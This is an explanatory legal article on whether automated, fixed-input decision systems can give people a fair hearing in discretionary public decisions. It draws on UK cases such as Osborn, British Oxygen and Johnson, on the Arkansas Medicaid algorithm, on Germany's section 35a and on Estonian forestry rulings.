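# The right to be heard in automated discretionary decisions: flagged issues and referral to a human

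## What a fair hearing requires when an official has a choice

The right to be heard is the right of a person facing an official decision to put their case to the decision-maker, who must then consider it. It is part of administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, and it developed around human officials who could read a letter or listen to an explanation. Authorities now leave more of this work to software. Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, cites a 2024 survey by the UK's National Audit Office, which found that AI was not yet in wide use across government bodies but that 70% of them were piloting or planning it. Much administrative software reads only a fixed list of data fields, so an applicant whose best argument fits none of them cannot present it to anyone. Some proposals would let the applicant flag the argument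 and would send whatever the software cannot handle to a human official. Whether this gives the applicant a real hearing depends on what a hearing is for, and is hardest to settle where the official has a choice.

### Decisions with and without a choice

Some official decisions involve no choice. If the law fixes the penalty for a late tax return, the official needs only the date the return arrived. Discretion is the legal power to choose between outcomes, or to weigh circumstances, when the law does not fix the answer.

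Until 1966, British businesses could claim investment allowances as of right. Parliament then replaced the allowances with grants that the Board of Trade "may" make towards new machinery and plant. In the House of Lords case *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid read the new Act as settling who was eligible but leaving the Board free to refuse a grant to a firm that met all the conditions. The Board still had to follow any policy it could find in the Act, act in good faith, and make a genuine decision. Beyond that, Lord Reid found almost nothing in the Act to guide it.

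A single phrase can also give an official discretion. Sales points out that deciding whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community" requires an evaluation, even if the law attaches a fixed consequence to the answer. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, think it almost impossible to cleanly separate true discretion from the ordinary vagueness of legal language. In their view, most software that seems only to apply the law already contains someone's interpretation of it. Even the case of the late tax return requires judgement if the taxpayer can plead a reasonable excuse.

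In an invented example, a city council runs a hardship fund, from which it may make payments to residents who cannot meet essential costs. Ms K applies online. The form has eight fields: income, savings, rent, household size, number of children, employment status, benefits received and debts. Her case is middling on those details. Her strongest point is that she looks after her sister for most of the week, unpaid, which limits the hours she can work and costs her money in travel and food. The sister is an adult and lives elsewhere, so she counts neither as a child nor as part of the household. The income field shows how little Ms K earns but not why. Ms K is the addressee of the decision, the person it is directed to. What she would like to tell the council about her sister is a representation, the legal term for a fact or argument that an addressee submits.

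### What a hearing is for

The UK Supreme Court gave a much-cited modern account of the right in *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013). Single-member panels of the board had considered three prisoners' cases on paper and declined to direct release or recommend a move to open prison. The prisoners' solicitors disputed the findings in writing and asked for oral hearings, which the board refused. The court held unanimously that the board had treated all three prisoners unfairly.

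The lower-court judges had argued that fair procedure exists to produce better decisions. *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, a commentary on the case from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, reports that Lord Reed accepted this as one of its benefits, because a decision-maker who hears the person gets all the relevant information and can test it. Ms K's council will not know about the sister unless Ms K can tell it.

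In his UK Supreme Court judgment, which databases also list under a second prisoner's name as *Booth v Parole Board* (2013), he wrote that a prisoner who can add something useful also has a legitimate interest of his own in taking part, because the decision matters so much to his life. He drew on a remark by Lord Hoffmann in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), a House of Lords case about terrorism suspects living under restrictions that the government had justified with secret evidence. Lord Hoffmann said that telling an accused person the case against him improves the chance of a right decision and avoids the "subjective sense of injustice" he may feel if the tribunal relied on material he never saw. He added that seventeenth-century lawyers liked to cite Genesis, where God asks Adam whether he has eaten from the tree, even though God already knows the answer.

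Lord Hoffmann gave the second purpose less weight than the people who quote him do. He thought a procedure could be fair despite an unavoidable feeling of injustice if disclosure would harm the public interest and was very unlikely to change the result. He joined the other judges in allowing the appeals only because he thought the European Court of Human Rights had left them no choice. In the same case, Lord Phillips took resentment more seriously, including that of the suspect's family and the wider public.

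The second purpose concerns both people's feelings and their standing, and a procedure can serve one without the other. On feelings, Lord Reed referred to research on prisoners who thought the board's procedures unfair, and on how their anger and despair affected their motivation and respect for authority. On standing, Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, notes that Lord Reed also relied on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, for whom applying a law to people means respecting them as beings who can explain themselves. A courteous letter might soothe Ms K's feelings, but it would not show her that respect if nobody at the council had thought about her sister.

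Administrative Law Matters identifies another reason for a fair hearing in the judgment, which is that officials are more likely to act as the law intends when they must listen to people with something relevant to say. So if the council does not hear Ms K, it could end up running a different fund from the one it has the power to run.

This matters in practice when the authority is confident of the result. If accuracy were the only purpose of a hearing, a council with very accurate software could argue that hearings add little but cost. American law leaves room for that argument. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* explains that the US Supreme Court in *Mathews v Eldridge* told courts to weigh the importance of the decision to the individual, how far the extra procedure would reduce error, and the government's interest in keeping costs down. Under Lord Reed's guidance,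 by contrast, whether fairness entitles a prisoner to an oral hearing is a separate question from how likely he is to win release, and the board should resist the temptation to refuse hearings to save time, trouble and expense.

Not everything *Osborn* requires should apply to a hardship fund. The prisoners' liberty was at stake in that case, and the amount of procedure that fairness demands varies with the facts and the stakes. Sales doubts that a parking fine based on a number-plate photograph offends anyone's dignity, at least if the driver can challenge it and offer special extenuating reasons. Ms K's case falls somewhere between parole and a parking fine. She probably does not need to meet anyone, and a written paragraph might be enough. European Union law takes a similar position through a general principle of good administration, which covers a hearing, access to the file and a reasoned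 decision. Galetta and Hofmann describe this principle as applying to national authorities as well as to EU bodies.

### Considering what the person says

A hearing is worth little if the official may ignore what they learn from it. English law addresses this with two further rules, one about the content of the decision and the other about the official's state of mind.

The first is the duty to consider relevant matters. In *Wednesbury*, a 1940s decision that English lawyers still treat as basic, Lord Greene said that if a statute indicates, expressly or by implication, that an authority ought to consider certain matters, the authority must consider them. It must disregard certain other matters. Sales notes an intermediate category, which the authority may choose whether to consider. Ms K would argue that the council must consider her care for her sister, because a hardship fund must by implication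 be concerned with whatever causes the hardship. The council might reply that it may consider caring duties but need not. A court would have to read the fund's rules to decide. Until someone has done so, her care for her sister is an unhandled condition, meaning a circumstance that may matter legally but for which the system has no input or rule.

The second rule forbids fettering, which is applying a policy so rigidly that the official never considers individual circumstances. *British Oxygen* is the usual authority. The company delivered gas in metal cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it had spent over £4 million on them in three years. The Board refused grants on any item costing less than £25. At the standard rate of 20%, grants on the cylinders would have come to more than £800,000. The company argued that the Board could not bind itself to a rule of this kind.

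Lord Reid disagreed, relying on a distinction from an earlier case about the Port of London. An authority may adopt a policy, tell the applicant what it is, hear him, and then decide against him unless there is something exceptional in his case, but it may not decide never to hear applications of a certain sort. The House of Lords accepted that a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications may end up with a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. That is lawful so long as the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing. The company lost on this point because officials had considered everything it put to them.

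Whether Ms K's argument is new depends on what officials have already considered. If hundreds of carers have already made the same argument to her council, and officials have considered it and decided that the fund should not cover such cases, then she is probably telling them nothing new and the policy can stand. If no official has ever considered the point, the council has to listen. Lord Reid tolerated a large ministry's rule-like policy because he assumed it had grown out of many past applications. That tolerance is harder to extend to a policy built into software that has only ever received eight fields of information from each applicant.

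According to Sales, judges increasingly accept that a consistent policy, with exceptions for unusual cases, makes government more predictable. An applicant sometimes has a right to a decision that follows the authority's own policy. Software is good at applying a policy consistently, and there would be fair grounds for complaint if one official paid Ms K and another refused her neighbour on the same facts. But the courts will not accept an authority that pursues "consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases", a phrase Sales quotes from a 1962 case.

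### The software and the people around it

The council could build its software in two ways. In a rule-based system, or "expert system", programmers write out the conditions, for example that the council pays if income is below one figure and savings are below another. Galetta and Hofmann count it as a strength that such systems apply the same criteria across large numbers of cases. In a learned system, developers supply records of past cases and the program finds patterns in the data that go with particular outcomes. For example, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, used by the British police force in Durham, took 34 pieces of data about a person, including age, gender and postcode, to predict whether that person would offend in the next two years.

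A learned system does not find a factor relevant in the way an official would. It picks up, as Sales explains, that the factor has tended to accompany a certain result. Such a system can also draw on far more factors than any written policy could list, and Sales allows that the decisions may be very subtle as a result. Yet the outcome for any one person is completely determined. For Ms K the difference between the two designs matters less than what they share. Both are fixed-input systems, which decide from a set list of data fields, and a list of 34 fields or 3,400 is no help to her if her sister is not on it. (A language model, which takes in free text, is another matter.)

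Some people do try to write outside the boxes on a form. In *HMRC v Tooth*, a 2021 UK Supreme Court case that Sales recounts, a taxpayer entered a loss in the "white space" of his tax return instead of the box that the revenue authority thought correct. The authority argued that the return was inaccurate because a computer would read it first, and computers look at each box separately. The court rejected this argument. It said that a document in English does not change its meaning because a computer reads it, and that the realistic view was that the computer had made a mistake.

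Whether anyone notices such a mistake depends on the role humans play in the decision. With a human in the loop, the software supplies information and a person decides. Sales gives the example of a Wisconsin judge who was given an algorithm's risk score at sentencing; the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had not been determinative. With a human over the loop, the software decides by default and a person steps in where necessary. European data protection law contemplates this arrangement when it gives people a right to human intervention on request. With a human out of the loop, people take little or no part in individual cases.

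These labels describe a person's place in the process but give little indication of what that person can do there. The label "in the loop" formally covers even the official Galetta and Hofmann warn about, who presses the final button on a file that software has assembled and has no practical means of checking it.

Nor does an authority have to use the same arrangement for every case. Sales sketched a staged system in his 2023 lecture: a person unhappy with an automated result fills in a longer form, the software looks again, and a human takes over if the person still objects. In 2025 he suggested that the rule against fettering might confine AI to an aid in discretionary decisions, for instance as a triage tool that raises "red flags" for a human to examine. (When the law permits more automation than that is a separate question.)

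A version for the hardship fund could start earlier, before the council has decided anything. Beside the eight fields is a place to raise a flag, a signal that something else about the case needs attention. Ms K uses it to write that she looks after her sister. The software has no rule for unpaid care, so it leaves the case unfinished and makes a referral, which passes the case, or perhaps only the question about her sister, to an official. This official, her reviewer, reads what she wrote and must decide whether it makes a difference.

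## Why a system with fixed inputs cannot answer an argument

Ms K's note about her sister went to an official because the software could not use it. The council could add a ninth field for unpaid care, and more fields later. This would help some applicants, but many arguments would still have no effect, because considering an argument takes more than storing it.

### What an official does with an argument

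An official who considers an argument first receives it in the applicant's own words. She then has to understand it. Ms K writes about her sister, but her point is that she loses working hours and spends money on bus fares. Next, the official judges whether the point is relevant under the fund's rules and weighs it against everything else in the file. Finally, the official replies, so that Ms K can see how her argument was dealt with and what to dispute if she disagrees. The official may do all this and still refuse the application.

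English law controls some of these steps more tightly than others. Judges decide which matters are relevant. Williams explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that the authority generally decides how much weight a relevant matter deserves. Only some decisions carry a duty to give reasons.

With a fixed-input system, people decide what is relevant and how to weigh it before any applicant appears. They do the first by choosing the eight fields, and the second by writing the rules or picking the past cases for training. Ms K's argument therefore comes too late to affect either decision. The data also don't show that anything is missing. An applicant with no sister could give the same eight answers as Ms K, and the software would return the same result for both applicants.

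### Five things Ms K might argue

Suppose the council has recorded her savings as £6,000 when she has £600. Whether the system is rule-based or learned, somebody can correct the figure and run the calculation again. A person may have to decide which figure is true, but the software doesn't need to understand the dispute. Such mistakes are common enough where staff copy data by hand. Brown, Richardson and colleagues, in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, describe a tool in Idaho that set care budgets for disabled people. Assessors transferred answers from about 17 pages into worksheets, and a judge found a high likelihood of human error.

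Ms K's care for her sister is harder to take into account, because the system has no field for it. Programmers can add one to a rule-based system once somebody decides how unpaid care should count, though this mostly helps later applicants. A learned system also needs past cases in which officials recorded unpaid care, and the council may have none. If carers have tended to have part-time jobs and large debts, and officials have tended to pay them, Ms K's figures might still resemble theirs closely enough to get her a payment, but only by accident and without anyone having considered her sister.

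Ms K might instead accept every figure and argue that her rent deserves more weight because it is the one cost she cannot cut. In a rule-based system, the programmers decided how much rent counts. In a learned system, the weight may vary with income or the number of children, and may happen to be what she wants, but it comes from old decisions and nothing she writes can change it. Those decisions may also be a poor guide. Idaho's developers had 3,512 records and used only the 733 they considered complete and reliable. According to Brown and colleagues, the court found the resulting tool so unreliable that its budgets were unconstitutionally arbitrary.

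The council may also have misread its own rules. Perhaps the code counts only people living at one address as a "household", while Ms K says the fund's rules include anyone who depends on the applicant. No entry in any field can settle this, because the disputed reading is part of the code. Once an official or a judge has decided the point, a programmer can correct a rule-based system by changing a few lines. Williams thinks such systems may give courts more to review than human decisions do, since programmers have to spell out criteria that officials often apply without noticing. A learned system may have no equivalent lines to change. If thousands of old decisions contain the misreading, developers would have to relabel them and retrain the model.

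Finally, Ms K may concede that the policy is lawful and goes against her, and ask for an exception. Programmers can include any exception they have thought of, but that does not help an applicant whose circumstances nobody foresaw. Learned systems can adjust the result to many more details, but Williams doubts that this amounts to individual treatment, and compares it with medicine. The cancer drug vemurafenib works only in patients whose cancer has a particular mutation, so doctors test each patient for the mutation before prescribing. When a model predicts that a person belongs in some category, there is usually no further test of whether she does, and perhaps none is possible. An official with a crude general rule and the power to depart from it may treat Ms K more individually than a model with thousands of inputs.

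The wrong savings figure is the only one of these problems that either system can handle in Ms K's own case without someone making a judgement about the fund. People can redesign the software to fix the missing field and the misread rule, but this takes longer with a learned system. Neither system can respond to her request for more weight or for an exception that nobody foresaw.

### A correlation is not a reason

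Williams uses an example to explain the objection to a payment that Ms K gets by accident. A marketing company used survey data to list the brands that each side in the 2016 Brexit referendum preferred, and HP Sauce came top among people who wanted to leave the European Union. Williams imagines a public decision to which a person's referendum vote is relevant, made by software that relies on sauce purchases. The software might well be more accurate than an official, but buying the sauce would not be a reason for the decision. People expect a relevant consideration to contribute causally to the outcome, and a correlated factor need not. Williams does not claim that the law already has an answer, and thinks the law's account of relevance will have to become much more sophisticated.

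Officials also use rough measures in place of the facts they need to assess. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a judgment about welfare software, describes an earlier dispute over fees for criminal defence lawyers. The government had set the fees partly by the number of pages of prosecution evidence, a rough measure of a case's complexity. The judges in that dispute accepted that such a measure will underpay some lawyers and overpay others, and that this can be fair if the scheme strikes a reasonable balance overall.

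The page count was open to argument in a way that the sauce is not. Everyone could see why more pages might mean more work, so the Law Society, which represents solicitors, could reply that the growth of electronic evidence called for excluding some kinds of it from the count. It lost on that point, but it had a rationale to argue against. If a model scored Ms K down because applicants with similar figures had usually failed, she could dispute the figures or the statistics, but she would have no rationale to rebut.

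### Two paydays in one month

The software in *Johnson* calculates Universal Credit, a UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Each month it starts from a maximum award and deducts 63% of the person's earnings above an amount known as the work allowance. These months, called assessment periods, are counted from the date the person first claimed.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, was paid £472 on the last working day of each month. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. If a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her pay came early and fell into the wrong period. In 2018, for instance, her paydays on 28 February and 29 March both fell in the period from 28 February to 30 March, and the next period had none.

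The sums below use her maximum award of £953.85 and the 2018 allowance of £192.

| | Payday stays put | Payday moves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay counted in first period | £472.00 | £944.00 |
| Pay above the allowance | £280.00 | £752.00 |
| Deduction at 63% | £176.40 | £473.76 |
| Award for first period | £777.45 | £480.09 |
| Pay counted in second period | £472.00 | £0.00 |
| Award for second period | £777.45 | £953.85 |
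| Total award over both periods | £1,554.90 | £1,433.94 |

The larger second award does not make up for the smaller first one. Ms Johnson loses £120.96, which is 63% of the allowance she could not use in a period with no pay. A claimant with her dates went without the allowance in four periods of 2018, losing about £484, close to the £500 a year Ms Johnson mentioned in her evidence.

The swings also harmed claimants. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used a food bank. A third, Claire Woods, wanted to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the National Health Service. But the service paid its staff on the last working day of the month, so she took secretarial and waitressing jobs with paydays less likely to cause swings.

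The claimants could not say that a recorded fact was wrong. Officials may replace incorrect earnings data, but the Court of Appeal held that the employers' reports were accurate. The lower court had decided that the department was misreading the rule, an argument none of the claimants had raised. Under the regulations, earned income is "to be based on" the amounts received in the period, and the lower court thought this wording allowed a payment to be counted in the month it was for.

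Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment on appeal, rejected that reading "with some reluctance". It could require officials to decide which period every bonus, commission and builder's lump sum belonged to. She thought the scheme was intended to let a computer do the calculation without an official's evaluation. The plan to automate helped determine how the court interpreted the law, to the claimants' disadvantage.

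Their remaining argument was that the department should have made an exception. The department's barrister accepted that the result was arbitrary and had no policy reason behind it. He argued that the assessment period was never meant to match a calendar month, and that a benefit for millions of people needs bright lines, which always produce hard cases. He also said that exceptions would undermine automation, which saved money and let awards respond quickly to changes in people's lives. The computer system had already cost £1.3 billion. One official put the minimum cost of a new calculator at about £7.35 million, while another spoke of many hundreds of millions. Correcting one case by hand would take about an hour and a half.

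Lady Justice Rose did not accept that programmers were unable to make the software recognise a claimant whose payday coincided with the end of her monthly assessment period, and move the second of two similar payments into the next period. The department had chosen monthly periods because most employees are paid monthly, and anyone can work out years ahead when a month will end on a weekend. It had already written other exceptions into the regulations, and had made later changes "without fatally upsetting the computer", the phrase that gives Meers's note on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, its title. All three judges held that the refusal to fix the problem was irrational in law, which claimants seldom succeed in showing.

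The Department for Work and Pensions responded by adding another rule. In October 2020, it laid regulations that would let it reallocate a payment to a different period, according to an answer in the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Disputes about earlier awards continued, and the Upper Tribunal (2023) set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful.

*Johnson* shows that a rule-based system can accommodate an argument for an exception if programmers can describe the exception in advance. Doing so took more than two years of litigation, and the case was stronger because the problem was predictable and affected perhaps 85,000 claimants. Lord Justice Underhill warned that courts should not call part of such a system irrational merely because it produces very hard results in some individual cases. A claimant with a problem unique to her would probably have lost.

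### The nurses in Arkansas

In Arkansas, the person affected could talk to a nurse, who came to the house. The state pays for home care for elderly and disabled people through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people in the programme, explains that until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and then decided how many hours of care to award. From 2013 the nurses asked more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. In 2016 the state kept the questions but gave the decision to an algorithm, which sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours.

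The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) gives the old maximum as 48 or 56 hours of home care a week, depending on the programme. Most people could now get fewer than 40. A state review found that 47% of recipients, roughly 4,000 people, had lost hours. Some others gained hours, but Legal Aid of Arkansas complained that the state had released no data on the size of the gains or losses. Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32, though Brown and colleagues note that his condition had not changed.

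A nurse could still listen to someone like Ledgerwood, understand why he needed help, and record what she learned as answers to the questions, but she could no longer decide how many hours of care he should get. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Legal Aid of Arkansas suggested that people who had received no clear explanation should open their appeal hearings by objecting that "I do not know what I must prove".

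The software also contained mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the company implementing it had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. Brant Fries, whose research group interRAI designed the algorithm, did not regard the diabetes version as an error, and New York also used that version. Both diagnoses were on Legal Aid's list of the factors that mattered in an assessment. A patient could therefore have told the nurse about her diabetes and watched the nurse record it, with no way of knowing that it would not affect her hours.

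Programmers can correct faults of that kind. The main rulings against Arkansas did not settle the separate question of whether a state may remove the nurse's judgement altogether. In November 2016 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for one recipient, Ethel Jacobs, because the state had not properly explained the cut to her (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016). She lost her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, and the judge dismissed her claims about hearings but left her free to bring them again. In May 2018 a state judge banned the algorithm because the department had given inadequate public notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018). A state can fix both defects with clearer letters and a proper rule-making process, while still leaving the nurse no say over the hours.

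A similar dispute has since begun in Nebraska over another interRAI tool. *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (Reyes, 2026) reported in August that a contractor was reviewing the tool. According to *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts* (Gonzalez, 2026), advocates asked the governor to pause the funding cuts in the meantime.

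### Officials who do not listen

A fair comparison is between software and real officials, who may not read every letter carefully. Williams points out that officials act on hunches and prejudices and treat similar people differently, and cites research linking judges' decisions to the results of their favourite football team. In *Johnson*, the claimants had dealt with Jobcentre staff, none of whom warned them that the date of a claim could cost them money.

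The wish for consistency was also behind the change in Arkansas. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that the federal Medicaid agency approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. During the litigation, a federal official wrote in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". This concern is reasonable, since different nurses may allocate different hours to people with the same needs.

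Software does not guarantee that consistency. Legal Aid of Arkansas says that at the federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. A software fault can also affect far more people than one careless official can, even if the software makes fewer mistakes per decision. Williams argues in software's favour that people can measure its bias and check whether an attempted correction worked, which is much harder to do with officials.

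For Ms K, a careless official is still different from software that has no field for a relevant fact. Suppose the staff at her council are so overworked that they properly read only one letter in five. She has a one in five chance of having her letter properly read, and if it isn't, she can complain that the official ignored a relevant matter. Software with no field for unpaid care cannot consider that fact for any carer, though it may well assess income and rent better than the tired staff. The case for relying on the software is therefore strongest when its fields cover nearly everything that matters, and weakest when the law gives officials a choice because nobody could list in advance what would matter.

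An authority may be able to use a formula and still hear a person's arguments. English councils have used formulas to work out support for disabled people, much as Arkansas did. Williams reports that the courts upheld these formulas largely because the councils treated the resulting figure as only a starting point.

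## When the law allows discretion to be automated

Legal systems differ on whether an authority may automate more of a discretionary decision than the calculation of a starting figure. German law forbids authorities to fully automate discretionary decisions. The UK has no such ban, so courts apply general rules about who may decide and how rigidly. Italian law lets an authority make much of its choice when it designs the software, provided an official can still change the result. Ms K's council would have to treat her application differently under each approach.

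### A ban on automating choices

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the leeway that German courts sometimes leave officials in applying a vague term, for example when examiners judge a candidate's work. The word "may" in a statute would usually rule out full automation, but a vague term like "hardship" would not necessarily do so, because the courts interpret most vague terms themselves.

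The ban covers only full automation. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a 2026 comparison of national laws, notes that German law has a separate category for decisions that officials make with the help of machines. Even where full automation is lawful, the authority must separately consider anything a party submits that the software cannot evaluate. German tax returns have a free-text field for this purpose.

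Several Spanish regions have similar rules. Catalonia's 2010 law on administrative procedure allows automation only for decisions that programmers can base on objective criteria and parameters. Andalusia's 2019 decree on electronic administration excludes value judgements. Ferrari Zumbini reports that in 2021 Aragon banned automated decisions that would require subjective criteria. The Catalan wording may be the easiest to get round, because a council could turn its hardship fund into a points table and argue that the table consists of objective criteria. The test under section 35a is what power the legislature gave the council, which a points table does not change.

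Ms K's fund allows the council to make payments but does not oblige it to, so under section 35a an official would have to decide her application. The section does not distinguish between grants and refusals, so an official would also have to decide every other application, including those the council is plainly going to grant. Ferrari Zumbini thinks such bans are wise but objects that they rule out many uses of AI in social policy and resource allocation. Such bans also return the whole caseload to the staff. If the staff properly read only one letter in five, the ban means that an official could consider Ms K's sister but does little to ensure that the official will.

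Germany does not apply the ban to tax or social security. Its codes in both areas permit full automation unless there is some reason for an official to handle the case, which is closer to a system of referral.

### The logging permits at Päraküla

Estonia has no general ban on automated decisions. Nyman-Metcalf explains in *Estonia* (2026) that separate statutes authorise automation in each field. The Unemployment Insurance Fund, for instance, may decide automatically when the circumstances and content of the decision make that feasible. It began granting benefits this way in October 2019 and refusing them in February 2023. The limits on automating discretion have come from court rulings in forestry disputes.

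An Estonian landowner who wants to fell trees notifies the Environmental Board, whose registration of the notice serves as a permit. The Board issues tens of thousands of permits a year, and its software could issue one within seconds, according to *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, a set of slides by Pilving, a judge of the Estonian Supreme Court. In 2021 the Board issued four permits for clear-cutting near the village of Päraküla, in a core area of the "green network", where the law requires it to check that logging will not damage the network. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting the area, so the Board had broad discretion, but the software could not consider the area's needs. A local environmental association challenged the permits.

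The lower courts dismissed the claims. In another forestry case, in December 2022, the Tallinn Administrative Court also rejected an argument that software cannot exercise discretion. The authority had replied that its software only applied clear criteria set by officials, who also checked the results. Nyman-Metcalf reports that the court was satisfied because a case with unclear parameters could move from the simplified procedure to a full one involving a human.

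The Supreme Court took a stricter view of the Päraküla permits and ruled all four unlawful on 28 September 2023 (Climate Litigation Database). ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports the court's reasoning that an authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its system's decisions and for the accuracy and completeness of the data, and that a human must take part if the available technology cannot meet the legal requirements. The court did not forbid the Board to automate its discretion. Pilving summarises the ruling as allowing automation of standard discretionary decisions but requiring a human official to decide complex or atypical cases. The court also did not suspend logging permits throughout the green network, which it thought would restrict landowners' freedom too much.

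Nobody had flagged the problem before the permits were issued. The landowners had no reason to, and the association could not have done so because the Board had not told the public about the notices. The court held that this omission was also unlawful. It suggested that the Board publish each notice in its information system and allow a week or ten days for objections. In *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal*, a review of Estonian logging disputes, Vaarmari and Palts read this duty as applying at least where the felling threatens the environment.

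On this approach Ms K's council could let software decide ordinary hardship applications, even though they involve discretion, but an official would have to decide hers. The Board could find out from its own records that a forest lay in the green network, whereas the council has no record of Ms K's sister. An authority can reasonably rely on applicants to flag what only they know, but it has a weaker excuse for missing something in its own files. The Board now has rules, described by the National Audit Office of Estonia, that send a permit to a specialist if the area has nature conservation restrictions.

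### Who may decide, and how rigidly

Ferrari Zumbini explains that a UK authority may use algorithms to exercise its powers unless a specific rule forbids it or doing so would breach another obligation, such as one under human rights law. But when a statute gives a decision to one person or body, no one else may normally make it. Sales therefore thinks an official should first ask whether there is any legal power to decide by machine. Courts allow civil servants to act in a minister's name under the *Carltona* doctrine, but Sales warns against assuming that this extends to software.

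Ms K's council could not rely on that doctrine anyway, since it is not a minister. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions, and software is none of these. The council would have to argue that it made the decisions itself when it adopted the software and its rules.

In *Khan Properties* (2017), a UK tax tribunal considered a penalty for a late tax return. The statute said that an officer could determine the penalty, and the judge read this literally to require a human being. That requirement would apply even if the officer had no judgment to make. In 2020 Parliament provided, with retrospective effect, that the tax authority may use a computer to do things that tax law leaves to an officer. A council running a hardship fund cannot rely on that provision.

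Australian judges have disagreed about whether a computer-generated letter expressed a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that offered to accept a lump sum and described it as including interest. Mr Pintarich paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed, because they thought a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how authorities actually decide, which sometimes involves no human thought, and he worried that authorities could otherwise disown their letters.

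The majority's view could harm Ms K whether the software awarded her money or refused it. If she received an award, the council might later say it had never made a decision. If she was refused, she might have no decision to challenge, though a court could still order the council to make one. Sales expects British courts to face the same question.

Even if the council has the power to use the software, the rule against fettering limits how it may do so. Sales suggests that courts may find automation inappropriate where officials are likely to need discretion case by case, or where a policy is likely to need exceptions. He therefore suggests that AI might only triage cases by raising "red flags". He also wants people to remain as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in an individual case, particularly in welfare and social housing. Officials would have to show that they had considered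 all the relevant data, that they had the authority and competence to change the result, and that their oversight was more than token. A court once found that a Home Secretary had given up his power by acting as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

Triage of this kind would not necessarily help Ms K, because nothing in her eight answers would make the software pick out her case as needing attention. The suggestion also leaves open who decides the applications that raise no red flag. If the software does, most applicants get a fully automated decision.

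If an official makes the decision, applicants face a different problem. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the special safeguards in UK data protection law do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences them. Huq would fill the gap with the rule that decision-makers must properly inform themselves, which was applied in a 1970s dispute about grammar schools in Tameside. A minister doubted that the newly elected council could select pupils in time for the school year, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not properly informed himself, because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers.

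Huq argues that an authority relying on AI must likewise inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. An official who received a recommendation to refuse Ms K would then need to know that it took no account of unpaid care. The duty is fairly weak, however, because the authority mainly decides for itself how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq thinks an authority that relies heavily on AI can still have to do more to meet this standard, while the administrative lawyer Paul Craig has questioned whether the standard is strict enough.

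It is hard to predict how English judges would apply these rules. Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) started from the premise that there was no clear understanding of how they apply to machine learning. In September 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, included public-sector automated decisions in its *14th programme of Law Reform*. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* quotes the Commission's view that creating a legal framework could reasonably be called "the most significant current challenge in public law". SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that the Commission also considers it unsettled whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system for a particular statutory function.

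The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) shows that the project was one of 20 under way in April 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published any proposals yet. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI more generally "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

### Discretion exercised in advance

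The German ban and the rule against fettering are both based on the assumption that an official makes the choice with the case in front of her. Ferrari Zumbini argues that when an authority fixes the weight of each criterion in advance, for example to set priorities on a hospital waiting list, it has already exercised much of its discretion, in a single decision that covers all the patients.

An advantage of this is that people can argue about the weights before they affect anyone, which they cannot do with an official's hunches. But an authority may also make the choice without realising it. Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a municipality that hires a company to improve its bus routes. The software might optimise for shorter journeys, lower costs or wider coverage, and moving a stop by 900 metres could improve the network while making the service worse for some residents. If the company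 delivers a single plan, the municipality has accepted the company's balance between these aims. It could instead ask for several plans based on different weights and choose between them.

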